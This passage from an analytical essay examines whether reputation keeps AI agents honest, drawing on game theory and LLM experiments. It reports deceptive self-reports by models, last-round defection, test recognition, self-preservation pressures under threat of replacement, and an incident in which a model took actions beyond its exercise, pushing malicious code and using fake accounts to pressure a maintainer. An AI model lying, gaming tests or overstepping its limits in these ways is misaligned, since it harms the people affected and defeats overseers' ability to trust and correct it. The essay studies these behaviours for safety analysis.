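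After each encounter, an agent wrote a short description of its partner and gave it a score between −1 and 1. The agent also described how it thought others saw it. It could then pass on its opinion of the partner as gossip, and decided whether to stay connected to them for future rounds. The language model made all of these judgments without a formula.

The agents played three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. In the second game, agents discussed a voluntary energy-saving programme and decided every five rounds whether to take part. In the third, a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the trustee could then keep to the agreed split or break it.

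Ren and colleagues ran each game five times and ended each run once the rate of cooperation had settled, so the number of rounds varied. The table shows the average rate over the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

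Reputation made a large difference in all three games, but gossip added only two to four percentage points to that effect. The agents could meet the same partners repeatedly and choose whom to stay connected to, so they could learn most of what they needed from their own experience. The gossip also contained few warnings. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of it was positive, and positive gossip can help an agent find good partners but does little to expose bad ones.

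It is less clear why reputation worked. The agents may have cooperated because they expected to lose partners if they didn't. But RepuNet also made every agent write about how others saw it, a step Ren and colleagues included partly to encourage appropriate behaviour. Some of the effect may therefore come from this reminder and not from the threat of losing partners. The version without reputation removed both the reminder and the scores, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

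The investment game comes closest to testing honesty, because the trustee makes a promise and can then break it. But the investor sees the actual split straight away, whereas a receiver who acts on a source's report may wait months to find out whether it was true.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

In the main game run by Zhu and colleagues, no two agents met twice, so an agent had no direct experience of its partner and could protect itself only by listening to others. Nine agents played the donation game for 36 rounds, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. After each donation decision, the recipient could tell the whole group about it in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers prompted every agent to care only about its own long-term payoff, gave it a discount factor of 0.99, and told it that the game would continue indefinitely.

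The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, classing four as chat models and four as reasoning models, and ran each setting five times. Without gossip, refusing to help is the only equilibrium, and no reasoning model ever helped. With gossip, the reasoning models helped between 69% and 100% of the time.

The reasoning models also responded to how much the future mattered. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, gossip can in theory sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode never helped when the prompt gave a δ of 0.1, helped 80% of the time at 0.5, and always helped at 0.99. OpenAI's o4-mini helped 1%, 97% and 98% of the time at the same values. GPT-4o mini helped almost every time at all three, so it did not behave as if reputation was its reason for helping. Such an agent is pleasant to deal with, but unconditional helpers like it undermined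 cooperation in the model by Pires. When the agents knew the game would end after 36 rounds, the reasoning models almost completely stopped helping.

Each agent acted as a donor only about four times in a game, which is too few to show how a reputation builds up or wears away over the long term. But the experiment does show that some models can read a description of the incentives and work out that a good reputation will benefit them.

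The results varied more in other settings. When both partners decided at the same time, DeepSeek's reasoning mode always cooperated, but Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick did so only 17% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also set up a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could save money by supplying poor goods, and buyers could post public reviews. This is closer to the position of a source, since buyers have to choose before they know the quality. With DeepSeek's reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. With GPT-4o mini, the share rose only from zero to 13%. With o4-mini, the share was 82% without reviews and 83% with them.

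When recipients could gossip only by sending a 0 or a 1, and nobody had told the agents what the numbers meant, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. It recovered to 99% once all the agents knew that 1 was good and 0 was bad. Donors wrote in their reasoning that a signal without an agreed meaning couldn't hurt them. A registry that publishes scores for AI agents would have the same problem if receivers disagreed about what a low score meant.

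### Whether the agents told the truth

Cooperation in these games mostly means giving up points to help another player. It doesn't show that an agent will report truthfully. An agent could be generous with its points and still give false accounts of what others did, as some did. In one message, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor for cooperating, though the donor had refused to help. In another, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B accused a donor who had helped of refusing, and advised others not to help that donor. Zhu and colleagues counted how many messages had each tone, but not how many were false.

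They did measure truthfulness in one extension of the donation game, where donors also announced what they had done. The recipient could still publish its own account, so a donor who lied risked being contradicted in the same round. The table shows how often agents helped in the original game and the extension, and how often donors described their own action truthfully.

| Model | Helped, original game | Helped, with self-reports | Truthful self-reports |
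|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |

The high rates of truthfulness at the top of the table are weaker evidence of honesty than they seem. A donor that has just helped has no reason to lie about it, so a model that always helps will get a perfect score without its honesty being tested. Refusals are more informative. Qwen3-235B refused every time and lied about it in 64% of cases. LLaMA 4 Maverick helped 15% of the time and was truthful 15% of the time, so if it told the truth whenever it helped, it lied about almost every refusal.

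Being able to speak for themselves also seems to have made some models less cooperative. Three of the eight helped at least 69% of the time in the original game but at most 22% of the time in this one. In one explanation, Qwen3-235B wrote that nobody had a record yet in the first round, so it could refuse to help, claim to have helped, and leave others unsure whom to believe when the recipient contradicted it. The plan failed, and agents running on this model ended up with nothing, while those running on DeepSeek's reasoning mode earned the maximum from mutual help.

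Such a loss therefore deters an agent only if the agent foresees it. A source that misjudges its own interests can lie even when the honesty condition holds and lying is unprofitable. A more capable agent may make this mistake less often, but it should also be better at recognising when a lie is profitable.

### What stayed fixed in the experiments

In both studies, each agent kept one name throughout the game. No agent could return under a new name or run extra copies of itself to praise its own conduct. The model and instructions behind each name also stayed the same, so an agent's partners were dealing with the same configuration that had produced its past behaviour.

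Zhu and colleagues never included more than two attackers. In one test, a single agent always refused to help and said nothing, and the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In a harder test, two agents never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers because they compared the gossip with their own experience. But two liars are easy to outvote, and the test doesn't show what would happen if most agents lied.

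Detection was also much easier than it is with most sources. The partner in each game always saw what the agent had done, immediately and without error, though false gossip could still hide it from the rest of the group. A false report about a distant event or the source's own private work may have no such witness. The experiments varied δ in the honesty condition but kept p high, so they provide little evidence of how agents behave when most lies go undetected.

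The prompts also told agents their goals and how they would be rewarded later. An agent that has to learn this from experience may fail to. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learned a donation game from rewards instead of written instructions. An action's effect on later rewards is hard to trace because it depends on what others say about the agent and how future partners react. Four existing training methods produced agents that behaved the same way towards everyone, even when treating partners differently would have earned more. A new method, which estimates how other players respond and traces each action's effect through those responses, reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. An agent may therefore be unaffected by a threat to its reputation if its training never connected its conduct to the consequences.

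### Language models as judges of reputation

Receivers may also let a language model decide who deserves a good reputation. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 21 models do this, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each of the 43,200 prompts described one person helping or refusing to help another, for example with money or food, and gave the recipient's existing reputation. The model then had to call the person who helped or refused "good" or "bad".

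Almost all the models rated helping a recipient with a good reputation as good and refusing as bad. The only exception was Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, which rated nearly everyone as good. The models' ratings differed on how to treat recipients with a bad reputation, which is the case that matters for punishing liars. If refusing to deal with a known liar damages a receiver's own reputation, receivers have a reason to keep dealing with liars.

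Pires and colleagues compared the models' answers with four rules from earlier research, then simulated a population of 100 players who copied successful strategies and all accepted the same judgments. The table shows how each rule treats someone who deals with a person of bad reputation, and how often players cooperated under it when the recipient gained five times what the helper gave up.

| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation |
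|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Newer versions were generally closer to simple standing, meaning they were more likely to excuse someone for refusing to help a bad person. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, the norm that produced the most cooperation.

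The ranking changed when players formed their own opinions and didn't share them. Under stern judging, a player who refuses to help someone looks good to observers who think that person is bad, and bad to everyone else. Disagreements then multiply, and cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's judgments fell almost to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation but was much less affected, because it judged players mainly by what they had done. A strict judge may therefore work well for a single shared registry but badly for receivers who each keep their own records.

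These cooperation rates come from simulated players who always accepted the model's verdict. The prompts also specified who had helped and who had refused, so the models didn't have to establish any facts. Someone judging a source must usually find out whether a report was false and, if so, whether it was a lie or a mistake.

Even when the facts were settled, nearly all the models changed some of their verdicts depending on the gender or cultural background that the names suggested, and the situation described in the prompt had a larger effect. Extra instructions also changed the verdicts. Models that Pires and colleagues told to maximise cooperation moved towards image scoring, a rule that had produced less cooperation than either simple standing or stern judging in the simulation with shared reputations.

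## What a short horizon does to the incentive

The honesty condition depends on the assumption that a source can always expect more dealings. If everyone knows which report will be the source's last, the source loses nothing by lying in it, because receivers have no later business to withhold. Receivers know this, so they will ignore the report whenever the source could gain by lying.

### Working back from the last report

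If receivers are going to ignore the last report, the source gains nothing by protecting its reputation when it makes the one before, so it will lie then too. Receivers who expect this will ignore that report as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier report, so receivers have no reason to believe any of them, however many the source was going to make.

Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) describes a well-known example by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which a chain store faces a possible rival in each of its markets in turn. Fighting the first rival would cost the store money but might scare off the others. The store won't fight the last rival, because there is nobody left to scare. Since the last rival knows this, fighting the one before it would not scare anyone either, and the same reasoning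 applies to every earlier market. Zhu and colleagues likewise prove that if the agents in their donation game know when it will end, a self-interested donor refuses to help in the last round and therefore in every earlier one.

Receivers may not think this far ahead. But even if they believe the source until they catch it lying, the threat of dropping it weakens as the end approaches. If a source earns 1 a week from being believed, δ = 0.99, and one lie in five is discovered, the threat deters lies worth up to 19.8 when there is no end date. That limit falls to 1.9 when ten weeks remain after the current one, and to 0.2 when one week remains.

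### A small doubt about the source

People do build reputations in dealings that they know will end. Kreps and Wilson explained this by changing one assumption in Selten's example, that the rivals are certain the store would rather not fight. In their version, the rivals see a small chance that the store enjoys fighting and always fights. A store that dislikes fighting then gains by fighting early, because rivals can't tell it apart from one that enjoys it.

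The same calculation applies to a source. Suppose receivers think there is a one in ten chance that the source is committed to honesty, meaning it would tell the truth even when it would gain from lying. Otherwise it is strategic. Receivers discover every lie before the next report, and a lie proves that the source isn't committed. They believe a report only if it is at least 50% likely to be true.

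A strategic source will lie in its last report, so receivers believe that report only if they put the chance that the source is committed to telling the truth at 1/2 or more. One report earlier, 1/4 is enough. At an estimate of 1/4, a strategic source tells the truth one time in three, which gives the report a 50% chance of being true. If it turns out to be true, the receivers' estimate rises to 1/2, just high enough for them to believe the last report. With three reports left the minimum is 1/8, and with four left it is 1/16.

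One in ten is between 1/16 and 1/8, so receivers are sure to believe the source as long as at least four reports remain. In a series of 100 reports, a strategic source will tell the truth in the first 96, because a lie would expose it and end its earnings, but it might lie in any of the last four. In Kreps and Wilson's example with the same numbers, the store keeps its rivals out until only three markets are left.

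Even if receivers thought there was only one chance in a thousand that the source was committed, a strategic source would stay honest until the last ten reports. Receivers who started by putting the chance of commitment at one in ten would still put it there after 96 true reports, because either kind of source would have made them. The example also assumes that every lie gains the source the same amount, so the source has no reason to wait for an especially valuable one.

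Kreps and Wilson assumed that the store would face all its rivals whatever happened. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2025) studies games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends for good. This risk can make a reputation useless even to a very patient player, who may not survive long enough to benefit from it. An operator that replaced an agent whenever a customer disliked its reports would create a similar risk. The agent would then have less reason to build a record of honesty, especially if customers disliked honest reports.

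### An uncertain end

Most sources don't know which report will be their last. If the dealings have the same chance of ending each week, the argument from the end has no known last report to start from. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, explains that this risk works like discounting. It lowers δ, which is the source's patience multiplied by its chance of surviving to the next week under the same name. The table uses a patience of 0.99, with v = 1 and p = 0.2 as before.

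| Chance of surviving each week | δ | Most valuable lie the threat deters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.990 | 19.8 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 0.891 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.495 | 0.2 |

A source with a 99% chance of surviving each week will last 100 weeks on average, and one with a 90% chance will last ten. For the first source, the threat of losing its reputation deters lies worth about six times as much as it does for the second.

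A deadline changes this, even if the dealings might end sooner. Rasmusen points out that the longest time the game could still run then shrinks to zero as the deadline approaches, so the argument that works backward from the end applies again. With a constant risk of ending and no deadline, a source that has survived for years can expect as many future dealings as it could on the first day.

### How long an AI agent lasts

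The shortest horizon an AI agent can have is a single conversation or task. If a coding agent summarises its work and then shuts down, its most important report is its final one. An operator may run the same agent for months, and the underlying model usually stays on sale for a year or more. A developer's line of models can continue for much longer.

Developers publish the dates when they withdraw models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that Claude Opus 4.1 lasted from August 2025 to August 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 to November 2026. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after its release, and the smaller GPT-4o mini in January 2027, two and a half years after its release.

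These dates apply to companies that build the models into their own software. The public can lose access sooner. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says it left ChatGPT in March 2026. Other companies can use it until April 2027.

A model that stays on sale for 14 months has a horizon of about 60 weeks. If it faced a constant risk of retirement that gave it 60 weeks on average, the limit would be about 7.3 with the numbers used above. But customers learn the retirement date in advance. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its generally available ones. With eight weeks left, the limit is down to about 1.5. The developer's own horizon is much longer than the model's because it still has its other customers to think about.

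When a model is replaced, the operator can give the new one the same instructions and stored memory, including notes on earlier dealings with a customer. The weights and any extra training the operator has paid for don't carry over. OpenAI shuts down specially trained versions of a model along with the original, and it advises customers to compare the old and new models' outputs before they switch. The replacement may therefore have the old agent's memories but behave differently.

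Users' attachment to a model can delay its retirement. OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred it, though it withdrew the model again in February 2026. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists honesty among the qualities that made the model distinctive. This is close to a model lasting longer because of its reputation, but Anthropic doesn't promise to do the same for other models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring a retired model back.

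### What agents do in the last round

Models behave very differently when they know a round is the last. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on a large set of games. For the cooperation games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, Affonso told the models in the prompt there would be ten rounds.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
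|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99–100% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round nine. In their written reasoning, the Gemini 3 models often discussed trust and reputation up to that point, then strategy and defection in round ten. This is how a strategic source would behave. For comparison, people usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

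The two Claude models may have been more willing to cooperate at the end than their percentages suggest. Some of their opponents were simple programs that always defected, and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated with a partner that had just defected. The percentages are also imprecise, because Affonso ran the largest models only once against each opponent in each game.

An agent may also defect at the end when it has nothing to gain. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to pay a total of 120 into a shared pool. If they fell short, they all risked losing whatever they had kept. The group would meet the target if each player paid 2 a round. In games that mixed two models, the pool was sometimes 12 units short before the last round, so 2 more from each player would have been enough. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B then paid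 nothing in 92% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 0.1%.

Qwen3-235B's choice was often a mistake even for a selfish player. When its five partners were programs that always paid 2 units, it paid its share for nine rounds and then nothing, so the group almost always missed the target by that one payment. When the risk of losing everything was 90%, paying the last 2 units would have let it keep 20 for certain. Keeping them left it with 22 units and a 90% chance of losing them all, which is worth 2.2 on average. Its behaviour seemed to depend on the round number instead of the stakes, and how often it stopped paying varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

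Some models cooperate as usual in the last round of a game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested. It had apparently learned that people cooperate more in open-ended games, but not why the last round is different. By contrast, in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent running on the older model Mixtral defected in the last of three rounds and explained that no rounds remained for reciprocity.

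An uncertain but short horizon can also have little effect. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which each game had a 75% chance of ending after every round. The horizon appeared in 146 of the 148 Gemini explanations counted, but in only 3 of 10 from OpenAI's model. One explanation from OpenAI's model included the 75% chance but still favored cooperating to build trust. Models that aren't told when a game will end have no last round to anticipate. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), cooperation averaged between 89% and 95% through the fifteenth and final round.

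### When others can see a broken promise

Most of these games measure cooperation, but Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, measured whether agents did what they said they would do. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and gave each other trust scores, which they received again before the next round.

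Some agents became much more truthful once the others could see what they had done. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round and 6% in the second. In a game about contributing to a shared pool, GPT-5.2 broke nearly all its announcements at first but only 1% in the ninth round. In the dining game, however, GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements throughout, so testing it in only one game wouldn't show how it responds to losing other agents' trust.

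Agents were sometimes honest without being cooperative. When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents shared a table in the dining game, they at first promised to order cheaply but ordered the expensive meal. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive meal. Their trust scores for each other rose, though they earned no more than before. An agent that defects in a last round might therefore still report truthfully, but none of these experiments tested whether an agent would report falsely in a round it knew was its last.

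### Whether later standing matters to a model

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, that an AI will break its word once keeping it stops being useful. They see human honour as a shortcut. Keeping promises earns people a reputation, and evolution could more easily give them a general dislike of cheating than make them keep promises only when their reputation was at stake. The researchers doubt that AI training will find the same shortcut. They also argue that nobody could punish a superintelligent AI for breaking a promise, so for the AI, gaining that much power is like reaching the last round of a game.

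They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they expect that a superintelligence won't, and they don't think a weaker AI can bind the more capable one it becomes. The same doubt applies to a developer's successive models, since one model's promise gives the next no reason of its own to keep it.

If training can make an agent unwilling to lie even when lying would benefit it, its honesty doesn't depend on a future reward. Such an agent would be the committed source in the earlier example, and would stay honest even in a round it knew was the last. The Claude models' behaviour in round ten fits this view. Affonso suggests they may value cooperation for its own sake, but says they may instead not have been inclined to apply backward induction.

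Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's reliability in the last round looks more like habit. Huynh and colleagues found that it contributed just as much when there was no risk of loss, so its contributions helped nobody. When the prompt said that only its own final payoff mattered, its contributions in the no-risk game fell from 20 units to 1.4. A trained habit may persist in the last round but not after a change in the operator's instructions. A receiver who can't see those instructions can't tell whether the model still follows the habit.

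There is some evidence that models respond to the prospect of being replaced, though not in a way that would help a receiver. Anthropic reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. But Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement when the company interviewed it beforehand. If a model does want to continue, the threat of replacement may give it a reason to hide its mistakes instead of reporting them.

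Developers could offer a model rewards that arrive after it is retired. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that developers compensate AIs that help people at the expense of their own interests, for example by giving evidence of their own misalignment. Developers would save the weights and other records to work out later what they owed. This could give an agent a reason to be honest even in its last report.

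The proposal depends on the model caring about a later payment and expecting to receive it. Redwood Research notes that AIs would have good reason to be sceptical, because people control what they see and remember, and often test them with invented scenarios. It suggests that developers choose a special phrase, never lie to a model when that phrase is present, and block customers from using it, so that a model could recognise a genuine offer. MIRI's researchers raise the opposite problem, that people can't tell whether an AI will keep its side of a deal. That matters less if developers pay only for reports they have already checked, because they don't have to rely on the AI's promise.

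## Sources that are honest until a lie is worth it

A strategic source can build a reputation by telling the truth for years on the many reports that matter little, then lie on one of the few that matter a great deal, when it has the most to gain. Economists call this cashing in on a reputation. This endangers any receiver who treats a long record of honesty on small matters as a reason to expect honesty on a large one.

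### Friends and enemies

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a receiver who depends on a source that is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Only the source knows which it is, and only the source knows the facts it is reporting on. The receiver can learn about the source only from how its earlier reports turned out. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, explain that the stakes in each period of Sobel's main model are random.

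Suppose a source reports every week to a receiver, who at first thinks there is a 60% chance that the source is a friend rather than an enemy. Both can see the stakes beforehand, which are 1 in 19 weeks out of 20 and 50 in the other week. The receiver gains the stakes by acting on a true report and loses them by acting on a false one, so it acts only on reports that are at least 50% likely to be true. An enemy gains whatever the receiver loses and gains nothing by telling the truth. After one lie, the receiver never acts on the source's reports again.

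An enemy in this position can lie successfully only once. Lying in an ordinary week would gain it 1, while waiting for the first big week is worth about 24 at a discount factor of 0.95. The enemy therefore tells the truth until the first big week, then lies. It would still wait if the stakes in a big week were only a little more than twice the usual.

Even a receiver that works all this out can't tell a friend from an enemy in ordinary weeks, because both tell the truth. It acts on their reports, but its estimate of the chance that the source is a friend stays at 60% however many ordinary weeks pass. In the first big week, the report therefore has a 60% chance of being true, which is enough to act on. Whether the report was true then reveals which kind of source sent it, but the receiver identifies an enemy only after acting on a false report when the stakes are high.

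On average, 19 ordinary weeks come before the first big one. If the source is an enemy, the receiver gains 19 over those weeks and then loses 50 in the big one, for a net loss of 31. If the source is a friend, the receiver gains 69 over the same period. With a 60% chance that the source is a friend, the receiver gains 29 on average, so it is right to trust the source even though it knows what an enemy would do.

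If the receiver thinks the source has only a 30% chance of being a friend, an enemy can't always lie in big weeks, because the receiver would ignore those reports. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth in two of every seven big weeks. This makes a big report exactly 50% likely to be true, and the receiver acts on about half of such reports. When a big report turns out to be true, the chance that the source is a friend rises from 30% to 60%, and an enemy will then lie in the next big week.

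An agent that secretly opposes you can be useful for as long as it hides its aims. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) describes a board that fills a post five times. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. A more effective candidate is worth 1 if they follow the board's preferred policy and 0 if they follow the opposite policy, and has a one-in-three chance of sharing the board's aims. A candidate who secretly disagrees with the board still follows its policy for the first three terms to keep the job, and half the time in the fourth. With such a candidate, the board gets about 3.9 on average over the five terms. If it had known the candidate's real aims, it would have chosen the safe candidate every time and got 2.5. But the stakes here are the same in every term, so the final betrayal can't cancel out everything the board has gained.

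### What twenty true reports show

How much a good record should raise a receiver's confidence in a source depends on what kind of dishonest source the receiver is worried about. Under Bayes' rule, the receiver multiplies the prior odds that the source is honest by how many times more likely an honest source was to produce this record than a dishonest one.

Suppose a source is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, an honest source is always right, and the receiver has checked 20 reports and found them all true. If a dishonest source lies one time in ten, it has a 0.9²⁰ chance of producing this record, or about 12%. The odds of honesty rise from 1 to about 8.2, a probability of 89%. If a dishonest source is instead strategic and never lies on small matters, and all 20 reports were true reports on small matters, it was certain to produce the same record. The probability of honesty then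 stays at 50%, however many such reports the receiver checks.

Receivers usually face a mixture of sources. Suppose half are honest, a quarter lie one time in ten, and a quarter are strategic. After a source makes 20 true reports on small matters, the probability that it is honest is 64%. More such reports can never raise this above 67%, because strategic sources also tell the truth on small matters. Most of the careless liars will have lied at least once in 20 reports, so the strategic share of dishonest sources rises from half at the start to about 89% among those with a perfect record. A receiver who deals only with well-reviewed sources will therefore meet fewer liars, but they will mostly be strategic sources waiting until a lie is worth it.

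The stakes of past reports matter more than their number. In Sobel's model, one true report in a high-stakes week was enough to show that a source was honest, but no number of true reports in ordinary weeks could show this. An AI agent that has correctly summarised 10,000 routine documents has given good evidence that it can summarise documents, but very little about what it would do if a false summary were worth a lot to its operator.

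### Lies among honest mistakes

In Sobel's model, a friend is never wrong, so a single false report exposes an enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to sources whose own information is imperfect, such as insiders and market gurus who can profit from how prices react to their announcements. Since honest sources are sometimes wrong, a false announcement no longer proves that the source lied. An opportunist can then manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

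Suppose honest sources are wrong 10% of the time and manipulators 20%, because manipulators make the same mistakes and also lie. Discovering a falsehood then halves the odds that the source is honest. A true report multiplies those odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so it takes six true reports to cancel one falsehood.

A manipulator that is wrong one time in five makes too few true reports to offset the false ones, so its reputation declines, but slowly. If receivers check every report, their estimate of the probability that it is honest falls from 50% to 5% after about 66 reports on average. By then it has made about 13 false reports, roughly half of them lies.

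AI assistants make enough honest mistakes to make dishonesty hard to detect. In NewsBench, about four in ten answers from two of the models contained a false claim. Suppose an honest assistant were wrong 40% of the time and a manipulated version 45%. A receiver who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the assistant was honest would have to check about 570 answers from the manipulated version to lower that estimate to 5%. If the honest assistant were wrong only 1% of the time and the manipulated one 6%, about 50 answers would be enough. Making assistants more accurate therefore makes it easier to catch a dishonest one.

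Receivers can learn more from each mistake if they note whom it favours. Suppose that in the example with error rates of 10% and 20%, half of all honest mistakes favour the source, and every lie does. A manipulator is then three times as likely as an honest source to report a self-serving falsehood. Receivers who track whom the mistakes favour need about 42 reports on average instead of 66. But they need to know what would favour the source, and users of a general assistant often don't know what its operator wants.

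Benabou and Laroque concluded that restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed when truthfulness is hard to verify. Such restrictions reduce the gain from a lie (g in the honesty condition) instead of raising the chance of discovering it. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to keep it away from questions whose answers affect its operator's income. For example, a shopping assistant would earn no commission on the products it recommends, so its users would have to pay for it in some other way.

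Receivers may tolerate lies even when they discover every one. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) models a patient source that always wants receivers to accept what it recommends, like an estate agent who earns a commission on every sale. The source also dislikes lying, and only it knows how much. Suppose 30% of properties are good buys, and a buyer gains as much from a good one as they lose from a bad one. If the agent recommends every good property and about 43% of the bad ones, half of its recommendations are good, which is just enough for buyers to keep following them.

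Pei proves that a patient source can come close to this result even if everyone knows it would rather mislead them, as long as receivers think its dislike of lying might be almost as strong as its temptation to lie. Pei describes this finding as a proof of concept for a special class of games. The honesty condition also assumed that receivers leave after one lie. If they instead stay as long as the advice is no worse than none, they may get advice that is barely better than none.

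### When an agent may recognise a test

Developers and governments test AI models before people rely on them, which gives a new model something like a record. But the tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. If the dishonest source that lies one time in ten could recognise nine tests out of ten, and always told the truth in those, it would have an 82% chance of getting through 20 tests without a lie. Passing them would then raise the probability that a source is honest from 50% to only 55%, instead of the 89% it would reach if the dishonest source couldn't recognise tests.

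The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models, says in *Investigating models for misalignment* that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity is a much harder scientific problem than measuring what it can do. Agents can also learn a lot about who is testing them. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, an agent that the institute ran in an isolated environment in April 2026 identified the institute by name, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

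In July 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute discovered the problem when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems.

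Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation to find out why the model had behaved this way. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5.

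Mythos 5 doesn't seem to have been exploiting its reputation, because it was trying to complete an exercise and had no good reputation to exploit. Sobel's enemy behaves well when little is at stake, whereas Mythos 5 misbehaved while reasoning that nothing real was at stake. If that belief had caused the misbehaviour, tests would make the model look worse than it is. But telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so the attacks probably didn't depend on that belief.

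The findings weaken two ways a receiver might judge a source that has no record. The receiver could ask the agent what it would do or whether an action is acceptable, but Mythos 5 often gave the right answer and attacked anyway. Reading the agent's written reasoning to tell a mistake from a deliberate wrong can also mislead, because an agent that gives bad reasons for what it does can look confused when it isn't. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this could make monitoring harder.

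Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The models should also behave better in ordinary use if training explains it, but they may not if the cause is awareness of the test. Newer models don't always behave better even in simulations. AISI found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

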